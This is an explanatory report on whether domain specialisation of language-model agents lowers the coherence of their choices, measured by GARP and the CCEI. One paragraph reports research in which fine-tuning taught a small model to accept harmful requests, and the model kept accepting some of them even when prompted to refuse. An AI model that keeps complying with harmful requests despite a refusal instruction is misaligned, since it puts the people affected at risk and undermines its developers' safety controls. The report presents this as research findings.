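# Does domain specialisation make language-model agents less consistent?

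## What specialisation and consistency mean for a language-model agent

A large language model is a computer program that learns from an enormous body of text and then produces text. The same model can draft a letter, write code and answer a question about tax. A general model is trained for many tasks and has no professional role. Companies often want something narrower, such as an economist, a clinician or an adviser to a biotechnology laboratory. They build this specialised agent by directing a general model to the one profession. Researchers have only recently begun to measure whether the specialised agent makes choices as consistently as the general model it came from.

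Wen (2025), in *Economic Rationality under Specialization*, deployed one OpenAI model, o1-mini, under several descriptions, including a basic agent with no profession, an economist, and a biotechnology expert with an emphasis on safety standards, ethics and research priorities. In every round, each version had 100 points to spend on two products, A and B, at stated prices. Biotechnology has no obvious bearing on this choice, so one might expect the biotechnology expert to divide the points about as methodically as the basic agent.

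Wen concluded that it does not. The claim is that specialisation makes a model's choices less coherent, as measured by GARP and CCEI (two tests from economics of whether a series of purchases fits one fixed objective), and that the loss of coherence is greatest when risk is high. If that holds generally, a company cannot rely on a small trial to predict how a specialised agent will behave when more is at stake, which is the case the company most needs to know about.

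### From model to agent

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how strongly each of its internal units acts on the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other parts. An agent is a system with extra software, known as scaffolding, that lets the model plan, use tools such as a browser or a memory store, and pursue a goal with much less supervision. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly describes agents as systems that make plans, work through several steps with uncertain outcomes, and act on their surroundings.

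By that standard, many of the "agents" in research on choice barely qualify. Wen's agents read two prices and return a budget split, and the task ends there, which makes the decision easy to score. But an agent that ran a laboratory's purchasing would make a long series of decisions, each affecting the next, and a budget experiment tests only one decision at a time.

### Role prompts, fine-tuning, and added documents or tools

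The easiest way to specialise a model is a role prompt, an instruction to act as a certain kind of person. Papers often call this a persona. In *The Persona Paradox*, Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) used a single sentence, "You are a ...", completed with an emergency physician or a nurse. The sentence becomes part of the context, the text that the model reads before it answers. It doesn't change the model's weights, so deleting it restores the general model. A role prompt also adds no new facts, because prompting is limited to knowledge that the model already has, according to *Injecting Domain-Specific Knowledge into Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of methods.

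A short prompt can still change several aspects of a model's behaviour at once. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares eight models on the same tasks with and without an assigned role. Seven of the eight scored higher for expert depth with the role, one of them by only a point. All eight became worse at following explicit, checkable instructions, such as a word limit or a ban on commas, by 17 to 30 percentage points. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) records which task models pick from a pair. Under an "evil" role prompt, their preferences had a weak negative correlation with their usual ones, of about −0.15. So a role prompt can change the objective a model appears to pursue, as well as its tone.

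Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as radiological images, and it changes the model's weights. It costs far more than a prompt, and it can't be undone by deleting a sentence, as a prompt can. *Injecting Domain-Specific Knowledge into Large Language Models* also lists the risk of catastrophic forgetting, in which new training erodes what the model could do before. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to accept harmful requests, and its acceptance rate rose from 0 to 100 per cent. When they then added a prompt telling the model to refuse such requests, it still accepted 26 per cent, whereas the original model accepted none under the same prompt.

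It is harder to predict how far a trained habit will spread. Across 120 fine-tuned models, Zhao and colleagues found that a habit tended to spread to other prompts when it was learned under a prompt close to the model's default assistant character, but not when it was learned under a more distant character. A company that fine-tunes a model as an "economist" may therefore also change how it behaves when nobody has asked for an economist, depending on how close that character is to the default.

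A developer can also give the model information and leave its weights unchanged. Retrieval software finds relevant passages, for example in a hospital's guidelines, and adds them to the context along with the question. A role prompt also enters the context, but it gives the model an identity rather than facts. *Survey of Specialized Large Language Model* (2025) cites a retrieval method that improved question answering by 4.7 points with no change to the weights. Retrieval's weakness is that the search takes time and may find the wrong passage. Developers can also add tools that let the model run a calculation or query a database.

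These methods are not interchangeable. Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026), in *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, gave GPT-4o-mini prediction tasks on five datasets and varied only how they specialised it. They scored the four classification datasets by F1, which combines the share of the model's labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds, here on a scale from 0 to 100. Job titles such as "data scientist" or "engineer" changed the score by a point at most. A written procedure from an expert raised it from about 42 to 96 or more on one dataset and from about 65 to 94 or more on another, and worked nearly as well without a job title. A tool that described the data raised F1 from 37 to as much as 79 on one dataset, changed it little on two, and lowered it from 35 to as little as 19 on the fourth.

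That experiment measured accuracy on a single older model, so it does not settle anything about consistency, but it does show that generalising from one kind of specialist to another is risky. Wen sometimes describes the experts as trained models, but they were assigned their professions in a written introduction. The result is therefore evidence about role prompts, and it applies only by analogy to fine-tuned specialists or agents that draw on a library of documents.

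### Repeatability, coherence and cross-task stability

Repeatability means giving the same answer when someone repeats a question or rewords it without changing its meaning. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) describe an airline's customer-service agent that receives the same refund request five times, under the same policy, and approves it three times and denies it twice. They define an agent's outcome consistency on a task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of its attempts that succeed. The score is 1 when the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 when it succeeds half the time. The refund agent scores 0.04 whether the policy requires approval, which makes it right three times out of five, or denial, which makes it right twice.

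They treat rewording as a separate test, which they call robustness. In one of their examples, a booking agent understands "Friday morning" but picks the wrong date for "Friday AM".

A set of choices is coherent if one fixed objective could explain them all. Suppose a laboratory's agent picks a vaccine project over a diagnostic test, the diagnostic test over a new freezer, and the new freezer over the vaccine project. These choices are incoherent because no ranking of the three options could produce them. An agent that made the same three choices every day would be perfectly repeatable but still incoherent.

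Cross-task stability is the degree to which a disposition measured in one task carries over to another. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, measured how boldly six models acted when they steered a drone, sorted patients by urgency and invested money. Five of the six kept nearly the same place in the ranking from most cautious to boldest. The sixth, xAI's Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious in the other two tasks, so its behaviour with patients would have been a poor guide to how it would fly. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes more generally that an apparent difference between agents can depend on the particular combination of agent and task. A specialist that looks erratic in one budget game may therefore not be erratic in other tasks.

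Researchers use these terms differently. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) use "stability" for what this report calls repeatability, and reserve "consistency" for behaviour that holds up across larger changes of task. Abdullahi and colleagues report a "consistency rate", the percentage of cases in which the answer a model writes matches the answer it internally gives the highest probability. This is a different property, and a specialist could score well on it while failing every test described above.

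### Consistent, correct and appropriate

An agent that makes the same mistake every time is perfectly repeatable. Rabanser and colleagues compare two agents that both succeed 60 per cent of the time. The first completes the same 60 tasks out of every 100 and always fails at the other 40. The second has a 60 per cent chance at each task. Their formula gives the first agent a score of 1 and the second 0.04. The first is much easier to work with, since its owner can find the 40 tasks it cannot do and hand them to a person.

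A coherent agent can also make bad choices. An agent that spends all 100 points on product A at every price is fully coherent, because "buy as much A as possible" explains each purchase, but it is useless if the laboratory needs product B.

An agent can be right to change its behaviour between contexts. An agent that sorts patients can err by sending too many or too few to the emergency department, and Abdullahi and colleagues treat neither error as always worse, since the proper balance depends on the setting. Mikaelson and colleagues offered Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, a gamble worth ten tokens on average. When the tokens were for the model, it valued the gamble the same as a guaranteed 9.1 tokens (the gamble's "certainty equivalent"). When the tokens were for a human, the certainty equivalent fell to 8.0. This difference would count as a defect under a strict score of cross-task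 stability, but many people would want someone gambling on their behalf to be more cautious in this way.

Some kinds of inconsistency are harder to justify. Mikaelson and colleagues regard stability under rewording as generally desirable, and it is difficult to think of a profession that calls for circular preferences. Rabanser and colleagues give the exception of a brainstorming tool, which would be a poor one if it returned the same ideas each time. Whether an agent should be stable across tasks nearly always depends on what its role requires, so it is not in itself a fault if a biotechnology expert buys differently from a general assistant.

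### What "risk level" measures

In Wen's experiment, low risk means that the prices of A and B vary slightly, and high risk means that they vary widely. The budget stays at 100 points, and the definition involves no probabilities. Mikaelson and colleagues instead kept the relative spread of the payoffs constant and raised the average payoff from $10 to $10 million. Their gamble always paid either half or one and a half times its average value, at even odds.

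For Abdullahi and colleagues, risk level is the severity of the medical harm that a wrong answer could do. They used the records of 1,466 emergency patients with a suspected stroke or transient ischaemic attack (a brief interruption of the brain's blood supply), along with 201 routine cases. For each case, the model had to choose between care at home, an ordinary appointment and emergency care. An agent could stay consistent as prices become more spread out but grow less consistent as the potential harm gets worse. "Less consistent when risk is high" is therefore three separate claims, and evidence for one does little to support the others.

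A model may also misjudge how risky a situation is, which is different from being too bold. Sun and colleagues separated the two by asking each model to rate the danger and then decide what to do. A model's risk attitude is how cautious or bold its decision is, given how risky it believes the situation to be. A role prompt could change either the rating or the risk attitude. A model told that it is an emergency physician might rate the same chest pain as more dangerous, or it might give the same rating but now send the patient to hospital. Both changes could increase hospital referrals, so counting referrals wouldn't show which had happened.

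The size of the payoff is the most immediate worry for a company that runs a trial before a full launch. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost identical answers however Mikaelson and colleagues reworded a small gamble. It valued the gamble at its average payoff when the stakes were $10, but at $10 million it would accept about 8 per cent less than the average in exchange for certainty. Repeating a trial with small sums would not have revealed this change. Nobody had given the model a profession, so some drift with stakes occurs without specialisation. A fair test of Wen's claim has to show that specialists drift further.

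## How to measure whether choices are coherent

Wen's claim relies on GARP and the CCEI, two tools that economists built to study shoppers. Both belong to revealed preference, an approach that infers what buyers want from what they purchase at different prices. This approach is convenient for studying language models because it requires only a list of prices and purchases. Researchers can't look up a model's objective, and the model's own account of its goals may not match its choices.

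### Revealed preference and GARP

Suppose an agent has 100 points to spend on products A and B in each of two rounds. In round 1, A costs 1 point and B costs 2, and the agent buys 20 units of A and 40 of B, or (20, 40) for short. In round 2, A costs 2 and B costs 1, and the agent buys (40, 20). Each purchase uses the whole budget.

At round 1 prices, the bundle (40, 20) would have cost 40 × 1 + 20 × 2 = 80 points, leaving the agent 20 points for more of either product. It bought (20, 40) instead, so if it has a fixed objective under which more is better, it must rank (20, 40) above (40, 20). In round 2 it bought (40, 20) when (20, 40) would have cost only 80, so the same reasoning gives the opposite ranking. No single objective can rank each bundle above the other. In both rounds, the agent spent 80 points on whichever product was more expensive.

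Now suppose the agent buys (40, 30) in round 1 and (30, 40) in round 2. Each bundle again costs 100 but would have cost 110 in the other round. The agent couldn't afford either bundle when it bought the other, so its purchases imply no ranking of the two and can't conflict.

GARP extends this check to any number of rounds and products. Let *x*ₜ be the bundle the agent buys in round *t*, and let *p*ₜ be the prices in that round. Then *p*ₜ·*x*ₛ is the cost of round *s*'s bundle at round *t*'s prices. The test has three steps.

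1. The bundle *x*ₜ is directly revealed preferred to *x*ₛ if the agent could have afforded *x*ₛ when it bought *x*ₜ, that is, if *p*ₜ·*x*ₛ ≤ *p*ₜ·*x*ₜ.
2. These comparisons can form chains. If *x*₁ beats *x*₂ and *x*₂ beats *x*₃, then *x*₁ is revealed preferred to *x*₃, even if the agent never faced that choice.
3. GARP holds if, whenever *x*ₜ is revealed preferred to *x*ₛ by either route, *p*ₛ·*x*ₜ ≥ *p*ₛ·*x*ₛ. In words, the better bundle must not have been strictly cheaper when the agent bought the worse one.

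The third step allows equality because an agent may be indifferent between two bundles that cost the same. The second step catches circular preferences, like those of the laboratory agent choosing between a vaccine project, a diagnostic test and a freezer. Chains matter only when there are at least three products (Crawford and Tian, 2026, *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*), because with two, any violation already shows up in some pair of rounds. The check also needs little computation. A standard method given in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) takes on the order of *N*³ steps for *N* choices, or about 16,000 for 25 choices.

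### Afriat's theorem

Any agent that maximises a fixed objective will satisfy GARP, provided it always has some use for more. It is less obvious that the reverse holds, and that every set of purchases that satisfies GARP fits some objective. The economist Sydney Afriat proved this in 1967. His theorem makes three statements equivalent:

- The purchases satisfy GARP.
- There are numbers *u*ₜ and *λ*ₜ, with every *λ*ₜ above zero, such that *u*ₛ − *u*ₜ ≤ *λ*ₜ × (*p*ₜ·*x*ₛ − *p*ₜ·*x*ₜ) for every pair of rounds.
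- There is a utility function (a rule that gives each bundle a score) that is continuous, increasing and concave, and every purchase has the highest score that the budget allowed.

Under a concave function, a mixture of two equally good bundles is at least as good as either. In the inequalities, *u*ₜ is the utility of the bundle from round *t*, and *λ*ₜ is roughly how much utility one more point would have added in that round. A bundle from another round can be better than *x*ₜ only if it would have cost more in round *t*, and the difference in utility can be no more than the extra points were worth. If it would have cost less, it must be worse.

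In the first pair of purchases, each bundle was 20 points cheaper when the agent bought the other, so the inequalities are *u*₂ − *u*₁ ≤ −20*λ*₁ and *u*₁ − *u*₂ ≤ −20*λ*₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −20(*λ*₁ + *λ*₂), which is impossible when both *λ*s are positive. In the second pair, each bundle was 10 points more expensive when the agent bought the other, and setting both utilities to 0 and both *λ*s to 1 turns each inequality into 0 ≤ 10. One utility function that explains this pair is the smaller of A + 2B and 2A + B. In round 1, A + 2B is the cost of a bundle, so no affordable bundle can score above 100, and (40, 30) scores exactly 100. The same holds for (30, 40) in round 2.

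GARP follows from the weak assumption that a slightly better bundle always lies nearby, yet any purchases that pass it are consistent with maximising a continuous, increasing and concave utility function, which *Revealed Price Preference* (2018) calls remarkable. Andrews (2026) concludes from this in *Revealed Rationality* that once a language model's purchases pass, no further test of the same purchases can show that they fail to maximise a utility function. Passing doesn't identify the model's actual objective, because many different utility functions usually fit the same purchases.

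### The CCEI

GARP is pass or fail, so an agent that makes 24 careful purchases and one small slip can fail it, just like an agent that spends its points at random. The CCEI, which Afriat also devised, measures how badly a set of purchases fails. It does this by ignoring comparisons in which the rejected bundle was only a little cheaper.

To calculate it, choose a number *e* between 0 and 1, and count *x*ₜ as directly revealed preferred to *x*ₛ only if *p*ₜ·*x*ₛ ≤ *e* × *p*ₜ·*x*ₜ. Then run the GARP test again, using the reduced budgets throughout. As *e* falls, fewer comparisons count and the test becomes easier to pass:

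CCEI = the highest *e* at which the purchases satisfy GARP

Strictly, the CCEI is the upper limit of the values of *e* that pass, and that limit may itself fail. In the first example, setting *e* to 0.9 reduces each budget to 90. The rejected bundles cost 80, so both comparisons still count and still conflict. At 0.8, the rejected bundles cost exactly as much as the reduced budget, so the agent could be indifferent between the two bundles and the conflict disappears. The CCEI is therefore 0.8. The second pair of purchases has a CCEI of 1.

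Many papers explain a CCEI of 0.8 by saying that the buyer "wastes" 20 per cent of its money. Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, objects that waste implies a goal the buyer could have reached more cheaply, while a score below 1 means that no single utility function fits the purchases. Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, give a narrower reading, which Echenique accepts. With a CCEI of 0.8, there is a utility function under which the buyer could never have saved materially more than 20 per cent of its budget in any round without ending up worse off. Under every utility function, the buyer could have saved very nearly that much in at least one round without ending up worse off.

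The difference matters when the two sides of a contradiction are unequal. In the worked example, swapping the two bundles between rounds would cut the total bill from 200 points to 160, a saving of 20 per cent, which happens to match the CCEI. Echenique gives another pair of purchases with a CCEI of 0.8 where the same swap would save 35 per cent, because one rejected bundle would have cost 80 per cent of the budget and the other only 50 per cent. The CCEI depends only on the milder comparison, since discarding that one is enough to remove the conflict.

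### What a random chooser scores

Whether 0.8 is a good score depends on what an agent with no objective would get. Researchers usually simulate such an agent with a program that picks a random point on each budget line, then score its purchases as they would a real buyer's.

The chance that a random chooser passes depends on the number of rounds and the prices. In Crawford and Tian's example with two budgets and two products, about 82 per cent of all possible pairs of choices satisfy GARP, so passing such a short test is weak evidence of coherence. More rounds create more opportunities for a contradiction, and with 25 rounds almost no random chooser passes.

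*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) provides the most useful random benchmark for language models. In its two-product experiment, 99.9 per cent of simulated random choosers violated GARP. The random choosers' mean CCEI can be calculated from the appendix, which reports that the model beat random choice on the same budgets by an average of 0.274 to 0.281, depending on the type of decision. Subtracting this margin from the model's own mean score gives about 0.72 in every case, and the figures for human subjects give the same result. On tests of this design, the useful part of the scale therefore runs from about 0.72 to 1, so an agent that scores 0.8 is less than a third of the way from random choice to full coherence.

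### GPT-3.5 as a baseline

Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-Turbo, the OpenAI model that then powered ChatGPT. They told it to act as "a human decision maker" and gave it four tasks, each with 25 rounds in which it divided 100 points between two options at randomly drawn prices. In the risk task, the options were two assets, only one of which would pay out, with even odds. In the time task, they were money today and money in a month. The social task split money between the decision maker and a stranger, and the food task offered meat and tomatoes. The researchers ran each task 100 times, which produced 10,000 decisions. They also recruited a representative sample of 347 people from the US population and divided them among three versions of the experiment.

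The standard version stated each price in the form "1 point returns 0.8 dollars". A second version restated the same price as "1.25 points return 1 dollar", which doesn't change which bundles are affordable. A third replaced the free division of points with a list of 11 options from the same budget line. The table gives the mean CCEI for each version.

| Task | Humans, standard version | GPT-3.5, standard version | GPT-3.5, restated prices | GPT-3.5, 11 options |
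|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Time | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Social | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Food | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

In the standard version, the model was more coherent than the people in all four tasks. Depending on the task, 81 to 95 of its 100 repetitions contained no violation. The people also did well by the standards of earlier research, in which mean human scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.99.

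Restating the prices undid much of this. In the social task the mean score fell to 0.698, no better than the random benchmark of 0.72. The model could still do the arithmetic when asked directly, as it had answered test questions about the restated prices correctly. Chen and colleagues suggest that it fell back on phrases common in its training text, such as an even split, when the format was unfamiliar, but they did not test this. Presenting the choices as a list of 11 options also lowered the scores, and the model chose options near the ends of the list more often. The random benchmark comes from free division, so it is only a rough guide for this version. Human scores also dropped in both versions, but by less.

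The paper's second measure is a Spearman correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that compares two rankings. It relates the ratio of A to B that a decision maker bought to the ratio of their prices. A value of −1 means that the agent always bought relatively less of a product when its relative price rose. GPT-3.5 averaged between −0.951 and −0.992 in the standard version, against −0.673 to −0.826 for people. With restated prices, its average was −0.053 in the risk task and +0.267 in the social task, so in the social task it tended to buy relatively more of whichever product had become relatively more expensive.

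Raising the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, produced more unusable answers but left the CCEI about the same. Telling the model to act as a decision maker of a given sex, age, education or ethnic group did not change the CCEI either. The result for these demographic prompts is early evidence that a role prompt need not make choices less coherent. It is weak evidence about professions, though, because the prompts also left the model's estimated preferences unchanged. If the model divides its points in the same way as a young child and as an elderly person, it may hardly be playing the role.

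GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and researchers have run similar tests on later models, but the comparison between differently worded versions of the test is still useful. A harmless change of wording lowered this model's CCEI by between 0.1 and 0.3. An experiment that compares a specialist with a general model therefore has to keep the wording of prices and options identical, or researchers may mistake an effect of the wording for an effect of the profession.

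### What the scores leave out

An agent can satisfy GARP with almost any preferences. In the social task, Chen and colleagues estimated how much weight each decision maker gave to its own payment, where 0.5 means that it weighted its own and the stranger's payments equally. The weight was 0.512 for the model and 0.735 for people. Both are compatible with perfect coherence, but the difference would matter a great deal to a company that wanted its purchasing agent to look after the company's money. Andrews therefore treats coherence as a supplement to other tests.

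A high score is also weak evidence of how an agent reached its choices. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* describes a worm that feeds as if it were maximising utility, and stresses that coherent choice neither requires reasoning nor proves it. Two-product tests are especially easy to pass with a simple rule. An agent that ignores prices and always spends 50 points on each product buys (50, 25) in round 1 of the worked example and (25, 50) in round 2. It scores a perfect 1 on the CCEI. It even scores −1 on the Spearman measure, because the same 50 points buy less of a product when its price rises. GPT-3.5 did more than split its points equally in the standard version, since its estimated preferences imply that it spent only about a third of them on a product that cost twice as much as the other.

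Andrews suggests that GARP tests may reveal more in richer settings, which are easy to create for language models. But Crawford and Tian find that adding products without adding rounds makes GARP easier to satisfy. In their simulation of a common laboratory design with 25 budgets, 60 per cent of random choosers pass once there are 20 products. An agent violates GARP only if it concentrates its spending on particular products in particular rounds, and random spending across many products tends to even out. Adding rounds slows this effect but doesn't remove it. An agent can therefore score better on a more realistic shopping list without being more coherent.

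The CCEI also has weaknesses. It can be 1 even when GARP fails, if one of the conflicting comparisons is an exact tie. Andrews proves that this has zero probability when prices vary continuously and at random and the agent spends its whole budget. The CCEI also depends only on the worst contradiction, so it ignores how many there are. Echenique imagines two shoppers, Alice and Bob, who each have two conflicting sets of tastes. Alice follows the first set in nine periods out of ten, while Bob alternates between them. Both have a CCEI of 0.8. The Houtman–Maks index, the largest share of purchases that are consistent with one another, is 0.9 for Alice and 0.5 for Bob. Echenique recommends reporting several such measures together.

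The CCEI's most important weakness for Wen's claim about risk is that it depends on prices. The agent in the worked example has a faulty habit of spending 80 points on whichever product is more expensive. This habit scores 0.8 when one product costs twice as much as the other, but about 0.95 when it costs only 10 per cent more, because the bundles the agent wrongly rejects are then barely cheaper than those it buys. Since prices vary most in Wen's high-risk condition, an agent with the same fault in every condition would score worse there even if risk had no effect on its behaviour. Comparing each score with random choice on the same budgets helps, but Echenique shows that this is only a partial remedy, because random choosers can score the same on two sets of budgets while the same inconsistent buyer scores differently on them.

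In people, coherence is not a single trait that one test can establish. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,055 shoppers' choices in a laboratory-style risk task with two years of their supermarket purchases of meat and vegetables. The average CCEI was about 0.94 in both settings, but shoppers' scores in the two settings were not correlated. In a second group, correlations between scores on risk, social and food tasks in the same experiment ranged from 0.25 to 0.41. These findings may not apply to language models.

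### Testing within one role

All these measures assume that the purchases come from a single decision maker. With a language model, the researcher has to decide what counts as one. Andrews argues that researchers should fix the model's role for each batch of questions and test for contradictions only within that batch, since choices may reasonably differ between roles.

Suppose that the two purchases in the worked example came from the same model in two roles. As a biotechnology expert, it always spends 80 points on product B, and so buys (20, 40) in round 1. As an economist, it always spends 80 points on product A, and so buys (40, 20) in round 2. Each role is coherent, since a fixed division of the budget always satisfies GARP. But pooling the purchases gives a CCEI of 0.8, so a researcher who pooled them would report incoherence that neither role displays. The pooled score would be informative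 only if the company wanted both roles to serve one objective, for example because they shared a budget for the same laboratory.

Andrews is stricter about wording. Within a role, he would describe the same choice in several ways and count contradictions between the answers. An economist agent would be inconsistent if it changed its choice when a price of 0.8 dollars per point was restated as 1.25 points per dollar. He would let the kind of purchase vary between batches, from groceries to retirement savings, and check each batch separately.

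A comparison between a specialist and a general model should score each on its own purchases, using the same prices and wording, and then compare the scores. The role also has to be clear enough to imply an objective. "You are an economist" does not specify whose points the model is spending or what A and B are for. If the model's purchases serve one purpose in the third round and another in the tenth, they may well conflict. The test would be correct to report that conflict, but a fuller description of the job might have prevented it.

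## Why a specialised agent might be less consistent, and why it might not

Wen suggests that specialised agents lose coherence because they pursue the goals of their profession at the expense of economic rationality. Other researchers have described how training on one domain damages unrelated abilities, which could cause a similar loss in fine-tuned models. But a professional role may also make an agent more consistent by settling questions that a general model would answer differently from one round to the next. These arguments lead to different predictions about prompts, fine-tuning and risk, so experiments can help to choose between them.

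### Competing goals

Wen describes the agent as making the choice *x* that maximises

*αL*(*S*, *x*) + (1 − *α*)*G*(*x*)

Here *S* is how specialised the agent is, from 0 to 1. *L* measures how well a choice serves the profession, and *G* measures economic rationality through GARP or the CCEI. The weight *α*, from 0 to 1, sets how much the professional goal counts. For a biotechnology expert, Wen uses a safety score as *L* and one minus the agent's GARP violations as *G*. As *α* rises, the agent favours safety more and, in Wen's view, chooses less coherently.

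*x* is a single choice, but GARP is a property of a set of choices. A single purchase can't violate GARP, so *G*(*x*) is uninformative. The obvious fix is to let *x* stand for all the purchases in an experiment. Andrews similarly proposes training models by scoring a whole batch of purchases together and applying a penalty of 1 − CCEI.

After this repair, though, *L* and *G* no longer conflict. Suppose that *L* gives every bundle a fixed safety score, and that more of at least one product always raises it. An agent with *α* = 1 ignores *G* and buys the safest bundle it can afford in each round. It maximises one fixed objective, so its purchases satisfy GARP and *G* is already as high as it can be. Wen assumes that *L* and *G* conflict, but nothing in the formula explains why they should.

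Competing goals don't generally make an agent incoherent, either. For example, *G* could instead be an ordinary goal, such as the speed of the laboratory's research. An agent that always gives safety a weight of 0.7 and speed a weight of 0.3 is maximising their weighted sum, which is a single objective.

Wen's two examples don't necessarily show inconsistency. In one, the agent spends heavily on safety equipment. In the other, it rejects every risky experiment, however large the potential reward. Either policy might ruin the laboratory, but an agent can follow it without contradicting itself. Wen treats a low CCEI as a sign of wasted resources, the reading that Echenique rejects.

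Wen also appeals to limited capacity. Wen's model includes a term for the share of computation or training data that goes to the specialised domain, and Wen compares the result to the tunnel vision of human experts. This explanation could apply to fine-tuning, but it fits Wen's own experiment poorly because role prompts don't reallocate training data. Tunnel vision could also make an agent more coherent, if the agent neglected the same things every time.

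### Fixed and shifting priorities

A role can cause incoherence only if the agent's priorities change between choices. An agent that always spends 80 per cent of its budget on A buys (80, 10) when A costs 1 point and B costs 2, and (40, 20) when the prices swap. It passes GARP despite its strong bias towards A. If it spends 80 per cent on B in the first round and 80 per cent on A in the second, it buys (20, 40) and (40, 20), the pair that failed GARP in the earlier example.

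Even a large change of priority may not show up in the test. Suppose the agent spends 80 per cent on A in the first round and 80 per cent on B in the second. It has reversed its priorities, but it passes because it bought mostly the cheaper product each time, as a bargain hunter would. At these prices, an agent violates GARP only if it spends at least two-thirds of its budget on the more expensive product in both rounds.

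One way a role might lead to this is by making the agent treat a high price as a sign of quality. For example, an agent told to act as a biotechnology expert and put safety first, but given no description of A or B, might guess that the more expensive product is safer. Its guess would then reverse whenever the prices did.

A role can also leave most of the decision open. Suppose the laboratory's rules require at least 20 units of A, and the agent has no stable preference beyond that. Both (20, 40) and (40, 20) comply. The agent follows the rules in both rounds but still fails GARP, because the rules don't determine how to spend the rest of the budget.

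Or a norm may apply only in some situations. In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) model a person as something like a language model that completes patterns. They argue that people often decide by asking what someone like them does in a situation like this one. In their account, working out which option has the highest expected value is a learned practice that people follow where it seems appropriate. A biotechnology agent that worked this way might look for value when prices are steady and switch to a safety rule when they swing widely.

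If that explanation is right, the safety rule applies whenever prices vary widely, and so in every high-risk round. The high-risk purchases should then fit one objective and the low-risk purchases another, with contradictions appearing only when a researcher scores the two groups together. Contradictions within the high-risk rounds alone would need a different cause, such as a rule that the agent applies in some rounds but not in others that are equally risky. Researchers can tell these cases apart by scoring each risk level separately before pooling them.

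They would also have to allow for the prices used. An agent that always spends 80 per cent of its budget on the more expensive product scores worse at first as the price gap widens. But once that product costs more than four times as much as the other, the agent passes a test of two rounds with the prices swapped, because in each round it can no longer afford the bundle it chose in the other. A wider price gap can therefore make this fault look worse or hide it, although the fault is less likely to go undetected in an experiment with 25 varied rounds.

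An agent's priorities can change even when its role prompt stays the same. *R²A* (2026), a paper on training models to play roles, separates role-play into two steps. The model first settles on a version of the character, then acts as that version would. The first step depends on the task as well as the role prompt, so one prompt can lead to different versions in different tasks. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) allows for some variation, because it defines a persona by values that stay constant while behaviour adapts, as when a person writes formally at work and casually to friends. GARP tests whether something similar holds for purchases when prices change.

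Some evidence suggests that roles can change a model's priorities without making them unstable. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) assigned occupations to four models. The occupations often changed how the models behaved in games about sharing money and taking risks, but had no significant effect on the CCEI in budget tasks. The games and budget tasks were separate, so these results don't establish that priorities also changed in the budget tasks.

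### How training on one domain can damage other abilities

Fine-tuning could reduce consistency in another way, because it changes weights that also support abilities outside the domain. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that general abilities fell by 33.2 percentage points on average after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. The paper notes that this loss matters most when a question needs both general and domain abilities, since losing either can spoil the whole answer. A biotechnology expert dividing a budget needs roughly this combination.

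Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training*, explain the damage geometrically. A model represents each feature, such as a concept, as a direction in its internal space. It has far more features than dimensions, so the directions can't all be perpendicular and some must overlap. When the model reads off the strength of feature *i*, it gets

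*a*ᵢ + Σ *a*ⱼ(*f*ᵢ · *f*ⱼ), summed over every other feature *j*

where *a*ᵢ is the true strength of the feature and *f*ᵢ · *f*ⱼ is the overlap between two directions. The sum is interference. In varied text, few features are active at once, so interference stays small. Narrow training data activate the same features together again and again, and training merges their directions.

Suppose "price" and "safety" begin with an overlap of 0.05. When safety is active at a strength of 1, it distorts the reading for price by 0.05. If biotechnology training raises the overlap to 0.5, the distortion is ten times as large, which may be enough to change the model's answer in a later task about a purchase that has nothing to do with safety.

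Some forgetting is only a loss of access to facts the model still stores. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a model on two sets of invented biographies, then fine-tuned it on new people whose details overlapped with only one of the sets. Recall of the other set collapsed, then partly recovered as fine-tuning continued, even though the model never saw the old biographies again. Recall later declined slowly. The researchers traced the collapse to a shift that moved all the old representations in the same direction and left their relative positions mostly intact. The slow decline came from accumulated changes specific to each fact.

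This distinction may matter for coherence, although the experiment tested only factual recall. A shift that pushes every answer the same way resembles a fixed priority, so the agent's choices would be biased but could still fit one objective. Changes that affect each case differently are more likely to produce contradictions.

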